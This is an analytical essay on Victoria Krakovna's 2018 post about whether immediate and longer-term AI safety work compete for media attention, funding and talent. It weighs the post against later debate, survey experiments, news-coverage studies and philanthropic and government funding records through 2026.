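# Victoria Krakovna's Post on Trade-offs Between Immediate and Longer-Term AI Safety

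## What the post argues and the dispute it joined

AI safety, in the broad sense, is work on keeping artificial intelligence from doing harm. Some of this work addresses immediate problems that existing systems already cause, such as biased decisions, loss of privacy and loss of jobs. Other work addresses longer-term risks from AI much more capable than existing systems, including the risk that people lose control of it. In *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?* (2018), Victoria Krakovna asked whether more effort on one kind of work means less for the other. She concluded that the two mostly don't compete and that each helps the other.

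Her post is about 600 words long. It first appeared on her blog, Deep Safety. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, republished it on 29 January 2018.

Krakovna belongs to one side of the dispute she was trying to settle. She is a research scientist at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and studies how to set good incentives for advanced AI systems, according to *Victoria Krakovna*, a short Future of Life Institute (FLI) biography that also lists her as a board member. In another FLI profile, she recalls that she became convinced of the importance of the long-term future and AI safety as a graduate student, which led her to co-found the institute. The FLI grants she cites as evidence therefore came from an organization she helped start. Her account of what donors and researchers would otherwise have done may still be right,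 but it comes from someone on the longer-term side.

Writers on the dispute now usually refer to two overlapping research communities, "AI ethics" and "AI safety". In the working definitions of *Whose Safety?* (2026), ethics research covers the harms AI systems cause to people and groups, such as discrimination and unaccountable decisions, while safety research covers aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. In her older and broader usage, Krakovna calls both kinds of work "safety", a choice that already leans towards her conclusion.

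### The argument, resource by resource

Krakovna begins with a complaint she says she often met among machine learning researchers and in the press, that worry about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in nearly every field) is a distraction from the real problem X that AI poses today. Her examples of X are algorithmic bias, technological unemployment, data privacy and interpretability, which is research on how a trained model arrives at its outputs. This distraction claim is hard to check as stated. Krakovna usefully asks what the two kinds of work could be competing for, and looks for a conflict over media attention, funding and talent.

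Krakovna did find a trade-off over media attention. She writes that most articles about advanced AI were alarmist pieces full of Terminators, which annoyed AI researchers and led some of them to dismiss the risks because of the caricature. She would have been very happy for the press to drop superintelligence altogether and write about today's systems. This would resolve the trade-off by giving all the attention to present-day concerns. A field would lose little by this if coverage only harms it, as she believed, but it would be a serious loss for anyone who needs public support for a law. Experiments could test whether talk of superintelligence lowers concern about present harms, but she had none to cite.

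She saw little conflict over funding, which she described as "two growing pies" that barely overlap. Much of the money for advanced AI safety came from donors particularly interested in it, and she names Elon Musk and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project. Such donors would be unlikely to pay for safety work that doesn't carry over to advanced systems, so in her view they were taking nothing away from immediate problems. Some of the money had even gone to immediate problems, since FLI's first grant programme paid for work on AI's current economic and legal effects.

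Krakovna judged that the longer-term field, which was still very small, had so far drawn a negligible number of researchers away from immediate problems. The two kinds of work also attract different people. Those who care mostly about social justice are more likely to study algorithmic bias, while those who care mostly about the long-term future are more likely to study superintelligence.

These conclusions about money and people rest on two kinds of reasons. The first is that the donor would not otherwise have paid for bias research and the recruit would not otherwise have done it, which can stay true however large the field becomes. The second is the field's size and growth in 2018, and it stops applying once the field is no longer small. Growth is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a budget can rise every year and still be smaller than it would have been without a rival.

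Krakovna also argues that the two kinds of work help each other. Both benefit if the AI research community cares about social impact and acts early on risks. She says they also share some technical problems, such as interpretability and adversarial examples (inputs that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a model gets them wrong). She wants more people to work on such problems in current systems while asking whether their methods will scale to later ones.

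Krakovna had already listed interpretability at the start of the post, among the "real" problems from which superintelligence supposedly distracts. At least one item on the critics' list was therefore on her own side's list too, which may be her best evidence, though she doesn't remark on it. Eight years later, *Whose Safety?* counts interpreting highly capable systems as safety research.

The post conflates two separate claims, "no conflict" and "mutual benefit". Two fields can draw on separate donors and recruits without helping each other, and they can help each other a great deal but still compete for the same grant, as two departments of one university do. To show that there is no conflict, Krakovna needs facts about donors, careers and newspaper space. To show mutual benefit, she needs cases where a method built for current systems later worked in more capable ones, or where researchers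 who came for one set of problems took up the other. She has a little evidence about conflict, chiefly FLI's grants, but only suggestions about where to look for mutual benefit.

Krakovna concludes that people who care about the safety of current and of future systems are "natural allies", and that arguing over whose issue is better is a distraction. Some of the proposed allies have rejected the alliance. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, report the linguist Emily Bender's view that people who warn of existential risk (human extinction, or permanent and drastic damage to humanity's future) are "not natural allies" of those concerned with present harms. Bender sees them as powerful latecomers who overlook the long-standing work of AI's critics. That objection would stand even if Krakovna were right about all three resources, because allies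 must trust each other as well as not compete.

Others hold a milder version of the distraction claim, which is closer to what Krakovna conceded. AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that works on real and immediate effects of AI, takes this position in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). It accepts long-term risks as serious but objects to the outsized attention that superintelligence gets in the debate.

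Researchers in the two communities usually don't discuss each other's field in their papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers from both and had a language model score nearly all of them on how directly they engage with the other field and how far they bring the two fields' concerns together. They class 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. That sounds worse than it is, because the class includes papers that never mention the other field, and a study of error rates in face recognition may have no reason to discuss extinction. Only 32 papers, more often from ethics, tried to discredit the other side, and 59 tried to build on both, which is still few for fields that are natural allies.

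### Presentists, futurists and bridges

Seth Baum also tried to reconcile the two sides. His paper *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which he had written by 2017, divides AI experts into "presentists", who want attention to go to existing and near-term AI, and "futurists", who want it to go to the radically transformative AI that may come later. As an example of the presentist complaint, he cites a 2016 *New York Times* article by Kate Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft. She wrote that warnings from people such as Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had "attracted millions of dollars and spawned a multitude of conferences", and called this hand-wringing a distraction from the inequality and discrimination that algorithms may already be making worse. Crawford mentions money as well as attention, so Krakovna's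 list of resources addresses a complaint that a critic had actually made.

Baum attributes the presentist position to researchers' distrust of speculation and their memory of the cycles of hype and disillusionment that have hurt their field. He says many futurists start from ethics. They reason that if all lives count equally, and future lives could far outnumber present ones, then whatever shapes the far future matters most. Baum notes the irony that the same principle of equality underlies opposition to racial bias.

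Baum also makes a point that bears on Krakovna's funding claim. Someone who reasons from the far future weighs transformative AI against nuclear war and global warming, and doesn't consider near-term AI a candidate for attention. If her donors think this way, the money they spend on advanced AI safety would otherwise have gone to some other catastrophe, not to research on biased algorithms. This is a better argument for separate pools of funding than the one in the post, although Baum is describing an outlook and doesn't claim that any particular donor holds it.

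His remedy is to draw the dividing line instead between "societalists", who want AI developed for the benefit of society, and "intellectualists", who want it developed for its own sake. Societalist presentists and futurists could then work together on professional norms, technical research that applies to any AI, and policy. To illustrate, he rewrites Crawford's paragraph so that it criticizes the celebration of AI as an intellectual triumph and lists both discrimination and existential threat among the things the celebrants neglect.

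It is an ingenious rewriting, but I doubt that it would satisfy Crawford.

Baum accepts that societalists will keep disagreeing about which impacts to work on, and Krakovna's complaint applies again once they have a budget to divide.

Stephen Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called the divide a mistake because the two sets of issues are connected. In the abstract, they argued that people focused on the long term should pay attention to the present because research directions, policies and collaborations that form now could change long-term outcomes. They also argued that people working on present problems could use the other side's forecasting and contingency planning.

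This adds policy to the case for mutual benefit, which in Krakovna's post rests on research culture and shared technical problems. It does little to support the claim that there is no conflict, and may even weaken it, because if today's choices determine later outcomes, it matters more who gets the money to influence them. Krakovna's post is not among the article's thirteen references.

### What "near" and "long" bundle together

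Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, doubted the categories themselves. They found that the two words run together four differences, each a matter of degree:

- Capabilities: whether the research concerns current AI systems or much more advanced ones.
- Impacts: whether it concerns effects on society now or effects much further into the future.
- Certainty: whether the problem is well understood or speculative.
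- Extremity: whether the researcher takes up harms of every size or gives priority to those that could be very large.

A typical "near-term" problem, such as algorithmic bias, involves current systems, immediate effects of any scale and good evidence. A typical "long-term" problem, such as loss of control over a superintelligence, involves future systems, later effects and weaker evidence. Other problems don't fit neatly into either group. For example, a gas-fired data centre that trains AI models serves current systems and certainly emits carbon dioxide, but much of the harm from warming will arrive over decades and fall on people who are now children or not yet born. Olle Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, lists AI's carbon footprint among the concerns of AI ethics, so a two-way split classes it as "immediate" even though much of the harm comes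 later. Prunkl and Whittlestone's own example is injustice from current algorithms that leads to lasting inequality.

The split can also make a near problem look distant. Häggström writes that as late as 2020 and 2021, estimates of the time until AI could rival humanity for control tended to run to decades, but they have since often shrunk to single-digit years, so he proposes dropping the label "long-term". Krakovna's own vocabulary has changed as well. Krakovna (2023) titled a post *Near-term motivation for AGI alignment* and began it by observing that people usually count this work as "longtermist". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks.

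Loose categories can obscure what a dispute is about. Prunkl and Whittlestone recount how the AI researcher Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom with survey data suggesting that experts did not expect superhuman AI any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's case never assumed it was imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was over how important and tractable it was to work on the risk now.

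Krakovna's argument is loose in the same way. In discussing funding, she sorts work by capabilities, asking whether it would generalise to advanced systems, but in discussing talent she sorts people by whether they care about social justice or the long-term future. These criteria can disagree. Someone may study government use of face recognition, a current technology, out of fear that it will entrench bad regimes for generations. That researcher does immediate work by the funding criterion but belongs with the longer-term people by the talent criterion. The more such researchers there are, the less safely Krakovna can treat the two pools as separate.

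Prunkl and Whittlestone cite the post among four works that use the near-term and long-term distinction, and they quote its phrase about a problem "that we are facing today with AI" to show how people define "near-term" by impacts. The phrase is Krakovna's paraphrase of the critics she was answering. They use her post as an example of the distinction they wanted to challenge, and their paper doesn't discuss her argument about resources.

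Krakovna nonetheless goes through the contested resources one at a time, which Baum, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, and Prunkl and Whittlestone do not do. They all look for common ground or better categories. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe the distraction argument in almost her terms, as a charge that existential risk diverts "talent, funding, and attention" from present harms, but they decline to judge it. Krakovna judged it in a form that others could check. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, in *Views on AI Aren’t Binary*, recommend this approach to disputes between the two communities, with contentious claims tested empirically where possible.

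She did not do the testing herself. The post gives no figures for the money, people or articles on either side, and it never defines the two categories it compares. Her list of resources may also leave out policymakers' attention. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, warn that a divided community may treat policymakers as a zero-sum good, and Sætra and Danaher likewise allow that regulatory attention could be scarce. Stix and Maas suggest that the two sides agree on particular policies, such as rules for military AI, while keeping their different reasons. That would help where both want the same law, but where they want different ones, they would still compete for limited legislative time, even with separate donors and recruits.

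## Media attention: does talk of superintelligence crowd out present harms?

Krakovna conceded more about media attention than about money or talent, calling its overall effect on the cause "highly negative". Her reasoning concerns researchers more than the public. If the people best placed to work on a problem know it only from its Terminator caricature, each new article drives away some potential recruits.

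This claim is plausible, though Krakovna cites no survey of researchers to support it. It is also a complaint about bad articles, and a careful article might have won over the same researchers. Her remedy, not talking about superintelligence, would eliminate the careful articles along with the bad ones.

Covering superintelligence less might also have done little to draw attention to present harms. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026), a study of AI news around the world, cites earlier research that found coverage before chatbots focused far more on productivity and efficiency than on governance or ethics. So in 2018, a story about biased algorithms was mostly competing with stories about useful new products, and an editor who dropped a story about superintelligence might have replaced it with another product story.

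### The case for distraction

Four AI researchers, including a vice president at Google, explained how talk of superintelligence could distract from present harms in a 2023 essay for Noema magazine. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues wrote *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* in response to a statement that the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published that May. Its signatories wanted the world to make the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority".

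The essay argues that calling something a global priority means ranking it above most other things, and not everything can rank that high. Governments pass only a certain number of laws each year, and academics can study only some of the risks. People also take cues from each other about what deserves attention, so public discussion tends to concentrate on one subject. A successful campaign about extinction would therefore draw attention away from surveillance, biased decisions and the effects of AI on workers, and perhaps from pandemics and climate change.

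Richards and colleagues add that rules written for one danger can make another harder to address. For example, limits on the open release of AI models make sense to someone who fears an autonomous AI spreading beyond human control, but they could also make AI systems less transparent and help a few companies keep a monopoly.

They also write that giving priority to existential risk may impair work on known harms, but that "the converse is not true". This asymmetry doesn't follow from limited attention, because an hour that a lawmaker spends on hiring software can't be spent on loss of control. It requires believing, as the four researchers do, that extinction by a rogue AI is extremely unlikely and that work on present problems would help to prevent it anyway. A reader who doubts the first belief has little reason to accept the asymmetry.

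Attention is finite, but a legislator who spends a morning on superintelligence may have taken that time from farm subsidies rather than from present AI harms. The essay acknowledges that talk of rogue AI could help by drawing policymakers and the public to AI safety, though it also raises the concern that this could backfire.

### Could one worry help another?

The law professors Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) make that possibility their main argument in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. They argue that the difficult step is getting AI onto the political agenda at all. Someone who cares little about privacy or discrimination may support regulation out of fear of catastrophe, and the resulting law can address all three. Their example is red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. It can reveal both toxic outputs and how much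 dangerous information a model contains.

Red teaming is a favourable example because both sides want it. But the two essays conflict directly on open release. Tokson and colleagues list deterring open-source AI among the possible benefits of regulation, while the Noema essay describes limits on open-source AI as a drawback.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the distraction claim as a formal argument and tested its premises. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute. In their version of the argument, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while calling for self-regulation, helps companies turn the conversation towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet. If it has these effects, according to the argument,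 it distracts from present harms.

For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains this better than talk of existential risk does. Executives in many industries were already powerful, and usually play down the risks of their products. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models.

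Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the claim is "largely unsupported", though they accept that some trade-offs may exist, since cleaning bias out of training data might do nothing against an existential risk. Their evidence is better against the charge that companies use doom as a smokescreen than against the argument from finite attention, which isn't among their four effects and gets only a short reply. Newsom's veto can also be read as support for the claim, since the legislature had already spent time on the bill he rejected.

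### What headlines do to people's worries

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, registering their hypotheses before each one. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

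Participants were assigned to one of four groups. One group read about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate risks and one about its benefits, each through five headlines with opening text. The control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

Participants then rated different outcomes of AI. Study 1 asked about capability, meaning how likely AI was to cause a harm or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this question mixed up two things, so in Study 2 they asked separately about likelihood (whether the outcome would happen within ten years) and impact (how significant it would be if it did). Study 3 used all three measures.

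The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings, in points on the scale, with an adjusted P value in brackets. A P value is the probability of seeing an effect at least that large if the headlines made no difference. The adjustment makes the test stricter, because testing many hypotheses will turn up some effects by chance.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
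| Capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (<0.01) | | +0.25 (0.01) |
| Capability to cause existential harm (1–10) | | | +0.31 (0.25) |
| Capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 (<0.01) | | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Capability to cause immediate harm (1–10) | | | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

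The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. All but one of the estimates in the last four rows are positive, whereas they should be negative if the headlines distracted people from immediate harms. In Study 1, the headlines raised concern about immediate harms, as Tokson and colleagues would expect, but the evidence for this was weaker in Study 3. Participants in Study 3 thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, but rated the impact of the two about equally.

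The exception is the impact rating in Study 2. Existential headlines lowered it by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, as the distraction claim predicts, and the adjusted P value of 0.051 just missed the usual 0.05 threshold. The drop did not recur in Study 3, where the estimate was slightly positive (β = 0.11, unadjusted P = 0.45). Study 3 deserves more weight because it was larger and each person rated every statement in a category instead of one at random. But it recruited only Americans, while half of Study 2's participants were British, so an effect confined to Britain remains possible. Hoes and Gilardi write in the text that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is more accurate than their title.

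Participants can also rate every danger nine out of ten, whereas an editor has limited space at the top of the page. The first two studies collected some rankings, which force people to choose between dangers, but the published test of distraction relies on ratings.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) did force a choice, but it aimed to find which warnings about AI would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. The study tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs and children scored highest and those about existential risk lowest. Existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups, and did best among people aged 18 to 24, who placed it fourth of six.

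The survey tested only three messages about extinction, and choosing a message in a survey is easier than signing a petition. Still, the result makes it hard to believe that the public finds extinction especially compelling. If talk of extinction distracts anyone, it is more likely to distract editors and lawmakers.

### News space and lawmakers' time

In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) used the arrival of COVID-19 to test whether a new worry displaces an old one. As attention to the pandemic rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. If the same is true of AI risks, Hoes and Gilardi could be right about public worry even if the critics are right about news coverage.

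Newspapers, however, mostly cover other harms. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, collected 12,385 articles that described negative effects of AI, from outlets in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. A language model sorted the effects into seven categories, and one article could count towards several. Of the American articles, 37% covered social, economic or environmental harms such as job losses and inequality, 31% covered malicious use and 20% covered discrimination or toxic content.

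Another 20% fell under "AI system safety, failures and limitations". This category covers AI that is unreliable or hard to explain as well as AI that pursues its own goals, so stories about loss of control must have made up less than 20%. Allaham and colleagues noticed that within this category, right-leaning outlets wrote about extinction, while left-leaning ones wrote about chatbots with weak safeguards. Their sample leaves out most articles behind paywalls, and a count of articles doesn't show which ones made the front page. But superintelligence did not dominate the coverage of AI's risks even in the period that included the extinction warnings of 2023, so the press was already doing much of what Krakovna had wished for.

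These shares can't show what the papers would have printed if nobody had mentioned extinction, but search data come a little closer. Swoboda and colleagues rely on a December 2023 analysis that used Google searches since January 2022 to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in other AI topics, controlling for general interest in AI. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3 standard deviations. Searches for copyright fell by 0.3, and those for "AI ethics" fell by 0.1. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

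The author thought this was weak evidence, since the method works only if no unmeasured event affected both kinds of search at once. Copyright is also a broad topic that often has nothing to do with AI. The small fall in searches for "AI ethics" is harder to dismiss, because its margin of error excludes zero and people in that field are the ones who complain of distraction.

The same analysis covered what governments did after the warnings of spring 2023. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement as well as larger dangers. President Trump has since rescinded it. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November, by contrast, three of the four roundtables on risk concerned existential threats or related subjects, and only one took up democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers explained that other international and national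 processes were better suited to present harms. That was a reasonable way to plan a summit, but world leaders still gave most of their time to one side's concerns. Biden's order is better evidence against distraction because it covered both sets of risks, though nobody knows what it would have contained without the extinction debate.

The analysis ends with doubt about whether the question was worth asking. People who agreed on the size of the risks would soon agree on how much attention they deserve, and without that agreement the dispute over distraction may never end. An indirect exchange between the philosopher Price and the Noema essay supports this. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) criticises a *Nature* editorial that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Price argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone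 may ignore it. For a threat to the whole species, he suggests a crude upper limit of about one in ten million, roughly the rate of serious accidents on commercial flights.

Richards and colleagues compared such reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite penalty makes even the tiniest probability decisive. Price accepts that tiny probabilities would be a problem but replies that the ones people claim for AI are far from tiny. Both sides agree that time and money are limited, but they disagree about how likely the danger from AI is, and counting newspaper articles cannot settle that disagreement.

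### From silence to an open letter

Krakovna's wish for silence did not last. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which she had co-founded, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that it wanted a six-month halt to the training of models larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, and no ban on other research or on products already in use. EMSNow's *Open Letter from Technologists with Plea to Pause AI Training* lists Krakovna among the signatories. She also signed the extinction statement that the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023.

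Both were attempts to get the kind of attention she had been ready to give up. Silence had suited a field that mainly needed the good opinion of other researchers, but a campaign to stop companies from training larger models needed public attention. The people giving the warnings had also changed. The letter's first signatory was Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and researchers can't dismiss his warning as easily as a picture of the Terminator.

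In August 2023 Krakovna advised people who discuss catastrophic risk in public to speak of an AI's "capabilities" rather than its "intelligence", and suggested replacing "superintelligence" with "superhuman capabilities". She argued that people define intelligence differently or connect it with consciousness, so the conversation drifts into whether a machine can really think. An AI that can plan, deceive and do scientific research could be dangerous whether or not it can. As in 2018, she wanted to keep a caricature from replacing the argument, but she was now trying to improve the discussion rather than end it. She bases the advice on her own experience of such conversations and offers no test of it.

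Trippenbach and colleagues, who work in advocacy and take the risk of extinction seriously, have returned to a position close to Krakovna's original one. They recommend that campaigners lead with concerns about jobs and children, then ask for measures that would also help against catastrophe, such as safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability. They point out that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the extinction warnings of 2023 and rose only in August 2025, after news coverage of a teenager's suicide that involved a chatbot.

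Under this plan, press coverage of present harms would build support for broader rules, a role the press did not have in Krakovna's 2018 remedy. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that the plan could fail. A public angry about chatbots harming children may be satisfied with parental controls and content warnings, which would not stop a more capable system from escaping human control.

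## Funding and talent: one pool or two?

Funding is better documented than attention, but the records show only what donors gave. Krakovna's argument depends on what her donors would have done otherwise, and she thought they would not have funded work on present harms.

A donation to longer-term safety takes money from work on present-day AI harms only to the extent that the donor would otherwise have funded that work. Suppose a donor gives $10 million to longer-term safety. If he would otherwise have given 20% of it to work on present-day harms, that work loses $2 million. If he would otherwise have spent all of it on malaria nets, that work loses nothing.

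Krakovna's image of "two growing pies" doesn't distinguish between these cases. If funding for present harms rose from $50 million to $60 million that year, both pies grew, but funding for present harms would have reached $62 million without the displacement.

### The grants that Krakovna cites

Krakovna's evidence is the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) first grant round, which Musk funded with part of a $10 million donation. The *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), FLI's call for proposals, gave priority to research on advanced AI and to near-term problems whose solutions would probably be first steps towards long-term solutions. FLI also wanted projects that ordinary funders, such as the US National Science Foundation, would generally turn down. Both criteria fit her view that the funding comes from a separate pool.

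Kumar (2015) reports in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) picked 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million. One team studied the economic impacts of AI and another studied human control of AI-driven weapons. FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* also lists a one-day summit in Washington on AI and the future of work. So some of the money went to immediate problems, as Krakovna wrote, but probably not much. FLI expected law, ethics and economics together to take roughly 15%, or about $1 million. Bostrom (2015) reports in *IEET Fellows and Affiliate Scholars Receive AI Safety Grants* that a single Oxford-Cambridge centre for longer-term AI policy received $1.5 million.

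These grants also weaken her main argument. Longer-term donors who were willing to pay for a summit on jobs might have paid for more such work if nobody had offered them research on superintelligence. If she relies on the grants as evidence, she can be less sure that the donors would have refused.

Open Philanthropy, the round's second donor, provides the best record of what would have happened otherwise. It added $1,186,000 because Musk's share was capped at $6 million and FLI would have had to reject promising proposals without more money. A year and a half into the projects, Open Philanthropy estimated that about eight of the 37 had been below the bar for funding when it decided to contribute. It also thought at least some of the six policy and strategy projects would have gone ahead without the round.

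Those estimates cover what the researchers would have done without the money, but Krakovna needs to know what the donors would otherwise have done with it. Open Philanthropy would probably have spent it on other catastrophic risks, as Baum's account of futurists would predict, because it had made AI a priority within a programme on global catastrophic risks. What Musk would have done is harder to judge. He pledged the money after leading AI researchers signed an FLI open letter, which suggests that the letter brought in new money, but he might otherwise have given it to anything.

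Open Philanthropy also became more worried about applicants who described their work as AI safety and then did what they would have done anyway. Where that happened, money meant for longer-term safety paid for ordinary AI research, the reverse of what the critics fear.

### What both sides have raised since

Groups that work on present harms kept raising money through the extinction warnings of 2023. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, which is nearly four times as much per year. On 1 November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced that they would give more than $200 million to efforts on current harms, but they gave no timetable. These commitments make a collapse in funding implausible. They are weaker evidence against slower effects, since foundations can take months to approve a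 grant and longer to change their priorities.

The larger commitments came later. In October 2025 ten foundations, including Ford, committed $500 million over five years to a joint initiative, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. The initiative's five priorities are democracy, education, culture, work and security. Its examples under security are driverless cars and automated credit decisions. The shared fund is still small. The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) reports $8 million in first awards and another $10 million for an open call. The 12 recipients work on issues such as workers' rights and journalism, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. The member foundations also make their own grants.

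Funding for longer-term safety has grown much faster. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026). It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest by the grant-making platform Manifund, covers 13 funders. Its figures add up to about $566 million given in 2025 and $1.85 billion expected in 2026. Many of these figures are best guesses, and some money is counted twice when one funder gives through another.

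Funding for both has therefore grown, as Krakovna hoped, but funding for longer-term safety is now very large. Humanity AI's commitment, which averages $100 million a year, gives a sense of scale, though it is only part of the money for present harms because governments also fund research on bias. If the donors in Manifund's digest would otherwise have given 5% of their 2026 money to present harms, that work would be losing about $93 million, nearly as much as Humanity AI's average year. The same share of FLI's 2015 round was $350,000. A small error in Krakovna's claim about donors would therefore matter much more now than in 2018, when it would have made little difference.

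The true share may be low. An earlier 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* observed that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had long supported AI safety, and that few donors had newly taken up the cause. So there is little sign that philanthropists are moving their money from algorithmic bias to superintelligence. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the expected 2026 total. Its biosecurity grants have also risen, from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million in the first part of 2026, so a dollar it withheld from AI safety might well go to preventing pandemics.

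Other donors pay for both kinds of work. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, may give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, by Manifund's estimate. It also added $50 million for 2026 to its fund for community organisations, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. Because the same organisation funds both, giving a larger share to one can leave less for the other.

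The Packard Foundation belongs to Humanity AI, but the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* records that Packard also helped pay for the AI Safety Fund, alongside four AI companies and Jaan Tallinn, a donor to longer-term safety work. Packard's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists two grants, totaling $450,000, for meetings at which leading scientists discuss how to reduce risks from AI. Packard made the second grant, of $150,000, under the heading "Just Societies, Democracy, Rights, and Governance". That budget could easily have paid for work on surveillance or discrimination instead, which makes this very small grant the closest example of displacement in these records.

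### Public budgets

Unlike the donors Krakovna had in mind, a government might pay for either kind of work. A public institute with a fixed budget has to divide its staff's time between, say, testing whether a model helps people make weapons and testing it for racial bias.

Britain looks like a case of this. According to Meyer (2025), its AI Safety Institute at first focused mainly on security risks and loss of control, and partly on societal risks such as misinformation and bias. On 14 February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. The announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, states that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the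 social effects of AI, was alarmed.

The change was real, but it is poor evidence that longer-term safety displaced work on present harms. The institute's new priorities include fraud and AI-made images of child sexual abuse, both of which are happening now. A new team was to work on such crimes with the Home Office. The government thus shifted its focus from some immediate harms to others, and the announcement doesn't mention loss of control. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, the AI Now Institute interpreted the move as a turn towards defence and national security. That interpretation fits the announcement better than the idea that people worried about superintelligence had won.

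Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, explained the change in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that it matched what the public expected of such a body, and that his department was dealing with bias through other programmes, including a Fairness Innovation Challenge. If those programmes received the money and staff that the institute no longer used for bias, nothing was lost, but neither the announcement nor the letter gives figures. Kyle also insisted that the institute's work wouldn't change, and its chair said it had focused on security from the start, so there may have been little work on bias to displace. On this evidence, the change was a political choice about the institute's purpose.

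A less famous American example fits the worry better. In its review of the 2015 grants, Open Philanthropy reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who works on advanced AI safety, argued for language similar to FLI's in an NSF call for proposals. Open Philanthropy lists this among the possible benefits of the round. But many kinds of computer science compete for the NSF's public money, and a call that favours one subject leaves less for the rest. Donors' motives don't protect other subjects here, because the money isn't the donors' own. It is unknown whether any research on present harms lost funding as a result.

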